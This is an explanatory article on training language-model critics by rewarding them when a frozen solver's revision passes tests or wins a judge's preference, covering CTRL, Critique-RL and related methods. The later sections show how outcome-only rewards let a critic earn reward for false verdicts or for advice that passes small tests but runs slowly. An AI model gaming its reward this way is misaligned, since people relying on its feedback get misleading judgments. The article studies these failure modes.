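# Training critic models by whether their feedback helps another model improve

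## What does it mean to reward a critic for another model's improvement?

A critic is a language model that writes comments on another model's work. The other model, the solver, does the task, such as writing a program or answering a question. (Papers also call it the actor, the generator or the base model.) The comments are meant to improve the solver's second attempt, and a growing body of research trains critics on that result. The critic writes its feedback, the solver tries again, and an automatic check scores the new attempt. That score becomes the critic's reward, so nobody has to write sample critiques for the critic to imitate. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the idea, a critic called Caddie that gives an agent analysis and advice in the middle of a task and is rewarded if the agent succeeds.

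### One round of critique and revision

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the solver had to write a Python function that checks whether every odd index of a list holds an odd number. Python counts indices from 0. As the critic described it, the solver's function also required every even index to hold an even number, which was not part of the task. For the list 1, 3, 2, 5, the right answer is yes, because indices 1 and 3 hold 3 and 5. A function with the extra requirement answers no, because index 0 holds the odd number 1.

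The critique had three parts. The diagnosis was that the function matched numbers against indices, which was not the task. The advice was to test directly whether the number at each odd index is odd. The verdict was "Incorrect". The solver then receives the problem, its own first answer and the critique, and writes a revision. A revision that follows this advice drops the condition on even positions. Some critics give no verdict (Caddie's format has only analysis and advice), but a verdict is useful when the loop runs for several rounds, because "correct" can signal when to stop.

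In symbols, let x be the problem, y₀ the first answer, c the critique and y₁ the revision. The critic, with parameters θ, draws c from a distribution Q_θ(c | x, y₀), and the solver draws y₁ from π(y₁ | x, y₀, c). A checker R returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one; for a program, R runs the tests. The outcome reward for the critique is R(y₁), and training searches for the θ that makes its expected value as large as possible:

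J(θ) = E[R(y₁)]

Nothing in this formula grades the critique as a piece of writing. Its only merit is what the solver does next.

### What feedback fixes and what it breaks

Feedback can make a solver's answers worse as well as better. Suppose a solver gets 40 of 100 problems right. After reading critiques, it corrects 15 of its 60 wrong answers and spoils 5 of its 40 right ones, so 50 answers end up right. The fixed share is 15% and the broken share is 5%, both out of all 100 problems. The new accuracy is the old accuracy plus the fixed share minus the broken share.

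Some papers divide by a different number. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports how often revision repairs an answer that was wrong (here 15 out of 60, or 25%) and how often it ruins an answer that was right (5 out of 40, or 12.5%). If a is the accuracy before feedback, the two rates combine like this:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × ruin rate

Under this formula, feedback that helps a weak solver can hurt a strong one. If both rates stay the same but the solver starts with 80 of 100 answers right, the feedback fixes 5 of the 20 wrong answers and breaks 10 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy drops to 75%. At these rates, the break-even point is a starting accuracy of two-thirds.

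A large net gain in accuracy can also hide many correct answers that became wrong. In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, revised its own answers to 1,319 school maths problems. It corrected 381 wrong answers and changed 44 correct ones to wrong. Accuracy rose by 25.5 points, but the model spoiled 19.1% of the answers it had initially got right.

The denominator a paper uses is worth checking. Xie and colleagues define their rate of wrong answers becoming right as a fraction of "initially incorrect solutions", but their numbers add up only as shares of all problems. When their untrained solver critiqued its own answers to hard programming-contest problems, it fixed 2.30% and broke 1.82%, and the difference of 0.48 points matches the rise in its success rate from 7.88% to 8.36%.

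### Why anyone trains a critic

That near-standstill is an old observation. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, with no outside information. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

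Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of loop. Huang and colleagues traced several of these gains to experimenters using the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was correct. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. The key kept the model from revising right answers into wrong ones, but provided no information about what had gone wrong in the others. Huang and colleagues therefore explained the failures without a key by saying that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

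They also raised an objection about computation that applies to any critic. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds used nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Critique has to improve results more than fresh attempts using the same computation would, and comparing it with a single first answer doesn't test that.

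The 2023 result is too strong as a description of today's models. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with five newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. On SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, revision without feedback removed about 66% of the errors on average, and the share of answers it changed from right to wrong never exceeded 2.1%. A model can check such an answer by plugging the values in. On reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, that share reached 13.25%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of a reasoning benchmark. Revision fixed 12.75% there, so the model's accuracy fell slightly. Zhang found a similar spread across 29 open-weight models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, but in only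 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

So the explanation from 2023 has held up better than the headline claim. Revision helps when a model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compared models with a matched group of people, reports that in other cases an unaided second pass behaves like a fresh attempt at the question, since the request to reconsider contains no new information.

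A trained critic is one way to bring in new information. It has no answer key when it is used, but it was trained on the results of many checked revisions, and some of what it learned may carry over to new problems. This information can go beyond what the solver could learn by itself. Polezhaev and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter solver on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require evidence from several passages, until it stopped improving. They then froze the solver and trained a critic for it, and success rose from 49.69% to 63.56%. The critic also adds computation when used, so Huang and colleagues' objection about extra computation still applies to this comparison, but the gain is hard to explain if a critic only makes up for an undertrained solver.

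### Three teaching signals

The oldest way to train a critic is to have people write feedback and teach the critic to produce something similar. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, relies on human-annotated critiques. A stronger model can also write the critiques in place of people. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *Critique-RL* that both kinds of labels are expensive and hard to scale.

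Rewarding the critic for a correct verdict takes less compute, because the solver does not have to revise its answer. If the answer key shows that the solver was wrong, a critique that ends in "incorrect" earns 1 and a critique that ends in "correct" earns 0. But this reward ignores the rest of the critique. For the faulty Python function, the word "Incorrect" alone would earn as much as the full explanation about odd and even positions.

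Rewarding a critic for the solver's later success favors explanations that the solver can use. A bare "Incorrect" leaves the solver to find the bug alone, so on average it should earn less than advice that identifies the mistake. But a critique with a false diagnosis still earns 1 if the solver repairs the program anyway, and a flawless critique earns 0 if the solver is too weak to carry out the advice. The reward also requires a task that a machine can check, through unit tests or a known answer.

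Developers can combine the verdict reward with the outcome reward. Xi and colleagues use both, calling the first direct and the second indirect. *ProCrit* (2026) also uses both to train a critic that helps detect sarcasm in pairs of images and text. The critic earns reward for scoring right answers high and wrong answers low, and more if a frozen solver improves after reading its feedback. Feedback with no visible effect counts as neutral.

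### How a score changes the critic

A reward of 1 or 0 doesn't specify which words the critic should write, so reinforcement learning relies on trial and error. The critic samples a critique, the loop returns a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the critic's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. The algorithm can raise or lower the probability of any critique because the critic is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

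How hard to push depends on the advantage, a number for how much better the text did than expected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the basic rule: a positive advantage makes the sampled text more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. For a critique with advantage A, the parameters move in the direction

A × ∇_θ log Q_θ(c | x, y₀)

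where ∇_θ log Q_θ is the direction that raises the probability of that critique. Only the critic's own probabilities and one number appear here. The solver's parameters do not, and this is why a developer can train a critic for a solver whose internals are closed to outsiders.

To judge whether a reward is better than expected, many reinforcement learning methods train an additional network to predict the coming reward. This network is a value function, but the field also calls it a critic. In Lambert's account, it is another copy of the model that outputs one number per token. It writes no feedback, and the solver never sees its output. Training a critic that does write feedback can also involve a value function, in which case the critic writing the feedback is what reinforcement learning calls the actor.

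Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, dispenses with the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it because a value network is typically about as large as the model in training, and because it is hard to predict a value for every token when only the last one receives a score. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input and takes the group's average reward as the expectation:

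advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the same faulty program. The solver revises the program once after each critique, and only the first revision passes the tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, 0.5, gives +1.5 and −0.5.) Every token in a critique receives that critique's advantage, even if some of its sentences are better than others. If all four revisions pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. The full method also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

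The outcome reward R(y₁) measures success rather than improvement, because a critic also receives a reward of 1 when the first answer was already right and the solver did not change it. Rewarding the difference R(y₁) − R(y₀) instead would make no difference within a GRPO group. The four critiques concern the same first answer, so R(y₀) is the same for each, and subtracting the group mean cancels it.

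A bigger worry is that a critic can be rewarded by luck. Suppose a solver repairs its program on 20% of second tries regardless of the critique, and a critic writes four useless critiques. At least one revision will pass in about 59% of such groups, and a useless critique will then receive a positive advantage. This noise favors no particular wording, so it should average out over many groups, though training then takes more computation. Averaging the results of several revisions per critique would reduce the noise. Polezhaev and colleagues allow for this, but by default they ran the solver once per critique and used groups of 16.

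### A frozen solver or a learning one

So far the solver has been frozen. Since only the critic is changing, a lasting rise in the reward on comparable problems must come from the critic. However, the critic adapts to one solver's tendencies and weaknesses, which another solver may not share.

In joint training, the solver learns along with the critic. *SAGE* (2026) puts several roles, including solver and critic, into one shared model and updates them together, though its critic produces scores rather than written advice. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) instead freezes the critic and trains only the solver, using the critic's step-by-step feedback on maths problems. As the solver changes, so does the feedback it needs. Advice that rescued an answer early in training may be unnecessary a thousand updates later. When both models are learning, it is also no longer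 possible to tell from a rising success rate which one improved.

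## How is a critic trained on the success of a frozen solver?

Xie and colleagues call their method Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning (CTRL). The solver and the critic start as the same open-weight programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but only the critic's parameters change during training. The critic is rewarded when the solver's revised program passes all of the problem's tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). An earlier method, RL4F (2023), also trained a critic for a frozen solver. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that both methods begin by having the critic imitate example critiques.

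### From the objective to an update

Write p(c) for the probability that the solver's revision is correct after it reads critique c:

p(c) = Σ_{y₁} π(y₁ | x, y₀, c) R(y₁)

The sum runs over every program the solver might write. The critic could also write many different critiques, so the overall chance of success is the average of p(c), weighted by how likely the critic is to write each one:

J(θ) = E[ Σ_c Q_θ(c | x, y₀) p(c) ]

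The outer average is over problems and first answers. This is the objective E[R(y₁)] from the previous section, written out in full.

To see how the critic should change, take the gradient with respect to its parameters θ. The solver is frozen, so p(c) does not depend on θ:

∇J = E[ Σ_c p(c) ∇Q_θ(c | x, y₀) ]

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible critiques. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log Q = ∇Q / Q, so ∇Q can be replaced by Q ∇log Q:

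∇J = E[ Σ_c Q_θ(c | x, y₀) p(c) ∇log Q_θ(c | x, y₀) ] = E[ R(y₁) ∇log Q_θ(c | x, y₀) ]

The last expression is an average over critiques and revisions, so the training loop can estimate it by sampling. The loop draws a critique and then a revision, runs the tests, and multiplies the result by ∇log Q_θ.

The loop can also subtract a constant b from every reward without changing the average gradient. The probabilities of all critiques add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and the term with b vanishes. b may depend on the problem and the first answer, but not on the critique. This is why an advantage can replace the raw reward.

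### Why the signal is noisy

The critic should learn which critiques give the solver a high probability of success, p(c), but a single revision shows only whether the solver passed or failed. Suppose the solver succeeds 60% of the time after one critique and 40% of the time after another. With one revision each, only the better critique leads to success 36% of the time, only the worse one does 16% of the time, and the two get the same reward the remaining 48% of the time. So nearly half of these comparisons don't show which critique is better, and 31% of the rest favor the worse one.

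The noise has two sources, and the variance of the estimate separates them. For a single parameter of the critic, let s(c) be the derivative of log Q_θ. For a given problem and first answer, the variance of (R − b) s(c) is

Var_c[ (p(c) − b) s(c) ] + E_c[ p(c) (1 − p(c)) s(c)² ]

The term before the plus sign comes from the random choice of critique, and the term after it comes from randomness in the solver's revisions. A good choice of b reduces only the first term. Reducing the second requires averaging over several revisions per critique, but CTRL runs only one revision for each.

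Xie and colleagues describe the variance as proportional to the number of possible critiques times the number of possible revisions. This is useful as a warning but not as a formula, because neither number appears in the exact expression for the variance. If a million possible critiques all led the solver to the same program, the solver would add no noise.

Xie and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that trains a value network to predict the reward. For a critic, this network has to predict from a half-written critique whether a program that another model has not yet written will pass its tests. Its predictions were unstable. Xie and colleagues argue that it is hard to assign credit to any one part of a critique because the parts depend on each other. For example, a correct diagnosis is of little use if the advice after it is wrong. Their evidence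 is the value network's training curve rather than a comparison of finished critics, so a better-tuned PPO might still work.

They switched to GRPO, which needs no value network. They sampled critiques in groups of eight and used each group's average reward as the baseline b.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved how much a group contributes when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of G samples succeed, the update is

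√(k(G − k)) / G × (average ∇log Q of the successes − average ∇log Q of the failures)

The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For eight critiques, it is 0.5 if four revisions pass and about 0.33 if only one does. If all rewards are equal, it is 0, and the critic learns nothing from that group. The proof covers only the first step on fresh samples and ignores GRPO's limits on update size.

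Groups with equal rewards are common on hard problems. If the solver's revisions of a program pass 10% of the time, all eight revisions in a group will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Bay and Yearick applied the same calculation to 215,608 maths problems, using the rates at which Llama-3.1-8B solves them, and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal. That model was answering the problems itself, but the arithmetic is the same for a critic. Xie and colleagues see an advantage in equal-reward groups providing no signal, since training then concentrates on programs where the choice of critique can make a difference. However, a critic whose advice almost never works also gets very little training signal.

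### Critiques written with the test results in view

This is one reason to prepare the critic before reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues did so without human critiques or a stronger model. The solver wrote a program, the sandbox ran the tests, and a template turned the result into a hint for the critic. If the program passed every test, the hint was that the draft was correct and the feedback should be short and positive. If it failed every test, the hint was to start over. If it was partly correct, the hint included an input with the expected and actual outputs. If it crashed, the hint included the offending code and the error message.

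The untrained model then wrote a critique with the hint in its prompt. Xie and colleagues instructed it not to mention the hint or give a direct solution, and discarded critiques that referred to the hint anyway. They then fine-tuned the model to produce the remaining critiques from the problem and the program alone, so it had to learn to find in the code what the test results had previously shown.

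An experiment on CodeContests, a set of difficult competitive programming problems, supports the use of hints. Without feedback, the solver solved 7.88% of the problems. When it revised its program using the raw test results, it reached 8.97%. When the same model first turned the test results into a written critique, it reached 11.76% and broke no correct programs. A written explanation makes the facts in raw test output easier to use.

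Fine-tuning did not transfer this benefit to a critic without test results. With the fine-tuned critic, the solver reached 8.36%, the same as with the untrained one. The fixed share rose from 2.30% to 3.52%, but the broken share also rose, from 1.82% to 3.03%. The critic's verdicts improved, so they do not explain the lack of progress. A plausible explanation is that imitation teaches the critic the confident tone of a critique based on test results but does not give it the results. When such a critic is mistaken, it describes a fault that does not exist, and the solver tries to fix a working program.

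### Reinforcement learning on 18,820 problems

For the second stage, Xie and colleagues took 26,443 problems from TACO, a collection from competitive programming sites. They removed malformed problems, duplicates and 47 problems that also appeared in their evaluation sets, which left 18,820. The solver wrote four programs for each problem, about 75,000 in total, so that the critic would see a variety of mistakes. With eight critiques per program and two passes over the data, training would take about 1.2 million critiques, each followed by a revision and a test run.

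The critic received no hints in this stage, and the tests affected it only through the reward. The table shows how well the solver then did on CodeContests with different critics. In runs of several rounds, the loop stops early if the critic judges the program correct.

| Critic | Problems solved | Fixed share | Broken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained, one round | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
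| Fine-tuned only, one round | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| GPT-4o, one round | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL, one round | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Untrained, five rounds | 9.21% | 3.76% | 2.42% |
| GPT-4o, five rounds | 12.48% | 7.03% | 2.42% |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

After one round with the fully trained critic, the result follows from the first success rate and the two shares:

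7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76

This equals what the untrained model achieved when it could see the test results. Compared with fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning raised the share of solutions that were fixed by about a third and cut the share that were broken by almost three quarters.

After one round, CTRL's advantage over GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, comes entirely from breaking fewer correct programs. Xie and colleagues averaged over five runs on the same 165 CodeContests test problems, or 825 attempts, and the solver's first program was correct in 65 of them. The solver fixed 40 programs and broke 17 with GPT-4o as critic, and fixed 39 and broke 7 with CTRL. CTRL's lead is therefore nine correct programs, too few to settle which critic is better in a single round. The improvement over no critic, from 65 correct programs to 97, is much larger.

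Over five rounds, CTRL also takes the lead in repairs, with its fixed share almost doubling to 9.21% while its broken share stays at 0.85%. Extra computation alone can't explain this, because only 9.21% of problems were solved when the untrained critic was allowed the same number of rounds. Xie and colleagues trained CTRL's critic only on single rounds, so its ability to keep improving a program was a by-product.

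The gains shrink with each round, however. Xie and colleagues model the loop as a Markov chain in which each round fixes wrong programs and breaks correct ones at fixed rates. At CTRL's first-round rates, the chain would reach about 22% after five rounds, but the real loop reached 16.24%. This is presumably because the solver fixes the easy programs first, and because a mistaken verdict of "correct" ends the loop for some wrong programs.

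The method worked best on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, one round with CTRL raised the solver's success rate from 30.54% to 33.21%, and five rounds raised it only to 33.39%. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, the rate rose from 77.83% to 78.84% after one round and was 78.68% after five. CTRL's critiques again broke fewer correct programs than GPT-4o's on MBPP+ (1.43% versus 4.18%). On LiveCodeBench, CTRL did better than GPT-4o because its critiques fixed more incorrect programs.

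### Correct but slow

The trained critic also made some programs slower. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the programs revised with CTRL timed out, compared with 10.54% of the solver's first programs and 8.93% of those revised with GPT-4o's critiques. Xie and colleagues suggest that the critic leads to more comprehensive solutions that take longer to run.

One of their sample critiques points to a simpler explanation. The task was to count the stretches of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The solver's program counted each kind with a fast scan and added the totals, so it double-counted stretches that meet both conditions. The critique mentioned the overlap but advised the solver to use nested loops to check every possible stretch. A string of 1,000 characters has about 500,000 of them. This approach is correct and easy to program, but it can exceed the time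 limit on long inputs.

A pass-or-fail reward encourages such advice whenever the training tests are small enough for the slow program to finish. One example can't show how often this happened, but it is consistent with another measurement. Revisions made with CTRL were less similar to the original program than revisions made after the model's own untrained critiques, with average similarities of 0.313 and 0.482 on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic often led the solver to write a different program, which may be slower than the one it replaces.

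### An old solver

Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so a success rate of 7.88% is a poor guide to what programming models can do in 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 points at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' time and submission limits, while the best human scored 498.27.

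Feedback still helps solvers of this generation. A smaller model in Ginsburg's work went from 291 to 468 points on the 2025 problems when it could repeatedly generate, evaluate and refine its solutions. But we can't assume CTRL's numbers would hold for these solvers. Feedback that helps a weak solver can hurt a strong one. With a strong solver, all eight revisions in many groups would also pass every test, and those groups would provide no training signal unless the developers found harder problems. CTRL did improve GPT-4o's programs, but GPT-4o is also an old model.

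### When no test can check the answer

A unit test can't grade a summary or a reply in a conversation. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replace the test with a comparison. The solver revises its answer after reading a critique, and another language model, the judge, decides whether the revision is better than the original. The reward, which they call critique utility, is the probability that the judge prefers the revision:

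CU(c) = P(y₁ is preferred to y₀), with y₁ drawn from π(y₁ | x, y₀, c)

To estimate a critique's utility, the solver wrote five revisions using it. The judge compared each revision with the first answer twice, swapping the order the second time, because language models tend to favor an answer for its position. A win for the revision counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The utility is the average over the ten comparisons, so six wins, two ties and two losses give 0.7. Using five revisions reduces the noise from random variation in the solver's output, but it takes a lot of computation. Each critic was trained on 8,000 first answers with four critiques each, which required 160,000 revisions and 320,000 judgments.

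Yu and colleagues collected all this data before training, whereas CTRL's critic keeps writing new critiques as it learns. They look for the critic that achieves the highest utility while paying a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting critic Q₀. This problem has a known solution:

Q*(c) = Q₀(c) × exp(CU(c)/β) / Z

Yu and colleagues use the four samples to estimate Z, the average of exp(CU/β) over the starting critic's critiques. They then train the critic to reduce the squared difference between log(Q_θ(c)/Q₀(c)) and its target, CU(c)/β − log Z.

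Suppose four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the value Yu and colleagues used, the target makes the best critique about 3.4 times as likely as before, the second about half as likely, and the other two about a sixteenth as likely. The second critique loses probability only because the sample happened to include a better one. If all four had the same utility, the target would leave their probabilities unchanged, so equal rewards provide no direction here either. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that four critiques may be too few for a good estimate of Z.

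The critics were tested on 2,500 new prompts covering dialogue, summarization, question answering, maths and programming. With an untrained Llama-3-8B as critic, the revisions had an average utility of 75.8%, calculated from GPT-4's preferences. Training the critic raised this to 84.3%, above the 82.2% for an untrained critic almost nine times as large.

Yu and colleagues also trained critics on the judge's direct opinion of which critique was better, without revisions. For Llama-3-8B, this lowered the utility to 72.9%. The revision-based method beat the direct method for all five starting models. One reason may be that revisions are easier to compare. When three doctoral students rated samples, pairs of them agreed on the better revision 73.5% to 79.5% of the time, but on the better critique only 58.5% to 63% of the time.

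Two results suggest that the gains don't come only from the critic learning to please the judge that supplies its reward. First, on tasks with known answers, revisions were more often correct after the critic was trained. With the Llama-3-8B critic, accuracy rose from 58.11% to 70.97% on GSM8K, though only from 39.32% to 41.08% on the basic programming tasks of MBPP. Second, the choice of judge made little difference unless the judge was very poor. Yu and colleagues repeated the training with judges that ranged from 69.7% to 90.1% accuracy on a standard test of preferences, and the final utility stayed between 82.6% and 84.7%. With a judge that was 54.2% accurate, little better than chance, it was 77.5%.

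These utilities are less impressive given that solvers revising their answers without a critic already reached a utility of 72.6%, as measured by GPT-4's preferences. The solvers would therefore have reached most of the 84.3% without the critic, but a reward based on the revision alone credits the critique for that part too.

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on writing tasks. Their solver's first drafts scored 72.33 out of 100. Revising without a critique added 0.97 points, and revising with a critique of a different draft added 0.55. Revising with a critic trained only on whether the revision was better added 2.11 points. That is 1.14 more than revising without a critique, so a little over half of the gain depended on the feedback.

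Kim and colleagues propose a stricter reward. Their judge sees the first draft, the critique and the revision together, and checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the solver followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. A critic trained this way added 2.78 points, an extra 0.67. But the judge again has to assess the critique itself, which a reward based on outcomes was supposed to make unnecessary.

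## Why can a critic rewarded only for revisions misjudge answers?

A critic rewarded only for revisions can earn full reward for a false verdict. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic for web pages that wrongly reported a fault in how a chat page let users select messages. The solver made a harmless change and the page still passed the relevant tests, so a reward based only on the revision would have counted the critique as a success. In another example, the critic correctly noticed that a page lacked an event binding, the code that connects a user's action to the page's response. One revision based on this diagnosis added the binding and passed the test, while another left it out and failed.

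Xi and colleagues, who presented Critique-RL at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, found that such errors don't average out over many critiques. Rewarding a critic only for revisions made it better at judging either right or wrong first answers, but worse at judging the other kind.

### Too cautious or too eager

Xi and colleagues trained a critic with 3 billion parameters for a frozen solver on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, and compared three outcome rewards:

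- The revision reward is R(y₁), the correctness of the revision.
- The difference reward is R(y₁) − R(y₀), the change in correctness from the first answer to the revision.
- The correction reward is 1.0 if the revision fixes a wrong answer, 0.2 if it preserves a right one, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

The revision and difference rewards made the critic too cautious. Its critiques led the solver to keep its answers, so the solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but didn't correct many more wrong answers. With the correction reward, the critic called for changes too often. The solver corrected more wrong answers but still changed right answers to wrong ones. Final accuracy was unsatisfactory with all three rewards.

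Xi and colleagues suggest that these rewards encourage helpful feedback but don't take the critic's verdict into account. This is plausible, but it doesn't account for why two of the rewards led to the same failure and the third to the opposite one, a difference that some algebra explains.

### Three rewards, almost one gradient

When the training algorithm compares critiques of the same first answer, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the first answer's reward, R(y₀), so the revision and difference rewards produce the same update. This explains why both had the same effect of making the critic cautious.

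The correction reward equals w × R(y₁), where w is 1 if the first answer was wrong and 0.2 if it was right. For any one first answer, it pushes the critic in the same direction as the revision reward. It only makes lessons from right first answers count a fifth as much. GRPO would cancel even this difference, because the group's standard deviation shrinks by the same factor:

w × (R(y₁) − mean) / (w × standard deviation) = (R(y₁) − mean) / standard deviation

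Critique-RL instead uses RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each sample with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation, so the factor of 0.2 does not cancel out. In a GRPO run like CTRL's, all three rewards would train the same critic.

The same holds for any reward that depends only on whether the first answer and the revision are right. For a given first answer, such a reward has only two possible values, one for a right revision and one for a wrong one. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whatever the two values are, as long as a right revision gets the higher value.

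### When a false verdict earns more

The algebra shows why the rewards resemble each other, but false verdicts have another cause, which is the critic's uncertainty. Take a set of first answers that the critic can't tell apart, and let p be the share of them that are right. Suppose the solver keeps any answer that the critique calls correct. If the critique calls the answer incorrect, the solver repairs a wrong answer with probability q and spoils a right one with probability d. Calling all these answers incorrect then gains (1 − p)q and loses pd. Under the revision reward, it is worthwhile only if

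p < q / (q + d)

A critic rewarded for true verdicts should call an answer wrong when its probability of being correct is below one half. If the critic is rewarded only for revisions, and the solver repairs 10% of wrong answers but spoils 40% of right ones, this threshold drops to 0.2. The critic then gets more reward for calling answers correct even if 75% of them are wrong, because warnings would make the solver spoil more answers than it repairs.

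The correction reward penalizes spoiling a right answer only a fifth as much, so the threshold rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.08), or about 0.56. The critic then earns more reward by demanding changes even if slightly more than half of the answers are right. Real solvers behave less regularly than this calculation assumes, but it reproduces both failures that Xi and colleagues saw.

It also suggests making the critic better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the critic could always do this, p would be either 0 or 1, and all three rewards would favor true verdicts.

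### Verdicts first, then revisions

A critic can judge answers accurately and still give feedback that barely helps the solver. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a critic on example critiques whose verdicts were correct. This raised its verdict accuracy on AIME25, a set of 30 competition maths problems, from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often gave vague suggestions or restated the problem, and some of its correct verdicts rested on flawed reasoning. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes the same weakness in verdict rewards and reports that adding a score based on several sampled revisions improved both critiques and answers.

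Xi and colleagues therefore train the two skills in order. They first fine-tune the solver on about 22,000 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions, so that it can follow critiques, and then freeze it. The critic starts from the same base model and learns to imitate 6,000 critiques. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, only its verdicts earn reward. In the second stage, the critic's objective is

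R(y₁) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) − β₂ × drift

Here drift measures how far the critic has moved from its state at the end of the first stage. Each stage lasts 500 steps.

In the simplified calculation above, the verdict term moves the threshold to (q + β₁) / (q + d + 2β₁). A weight β₁ of 0.2 would raise it from 0.2 to 0.33, and a weight of 0.9 would raise it to 0.43. This weakens the incentive for false verdicts but doesn't remove it. The first stage also helps by leaving fewer answers that the critic can't tell apart.

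The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74% | – |
| Imitation only | 51.84% | 67.59% |
| CTRL-style | 53.86% | 71.42% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% | 85.20% |

On GSM8K, Critique-RL also beat the CTRL-style critic, with 87.72% against 81.35%. On AQuA, a multiple-choice maths test, Critique-RL scored 65.75% against 64.96%, a difference of two questions out of 254.

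Extra computation also seems unlikely to explain Critique-RL's gains. One round with the critic requires three generations: an answer, a critique and a revision. Xi and colleagues compared this with training the solver itself by reinforcement learning and taking a majority vote over 12 of its answers. The vote reached 56.75% on MATH, less than the 58.40% from a single round with the critic. SCoRe, a method that trains one model to correct itself, reached 56.52%.

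### What the ablations support

The CTRL-style critic used GRPO while Critique-RL used RLOO, so the verdict reward isn't the only difference between them. Xi and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-3B, which removed parts of their own method, are a cleaner comparison.

| Version | MATH accuracy | MATH verdicts | AQuA accuracy | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
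| Without the first stage | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Without the second stage | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Second stage without verdict term and drift penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Difference reward in the second stage | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Correction reward in the second stage | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

The revision reward can undo some of what the critic learned about judging answers. Verdict accuracy on AQuA was 68.2% at the end of the first stage. The second stage lowered it to 61.6% when run without its safeguards, but raised it to 69.9% with them.

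The differences in final accuracy are harder to interpret. The difference reward scored 0.4 points lower than the revision reward on MATH and 2.8 points lower on AQuA, which Xi and colleagues suggest is because the revision reward matches the test more closely. But if RLOO compares critiques of the same first answer, the two rewards produce identical updates, and these gaps must be due to chance. Removing the first stage also lowered accuracy on AQuA by 2.8 points, so the AQuA result can't show that the first stage matters. The 1.0-point drop on MATH is somewhat better evidence that it does.

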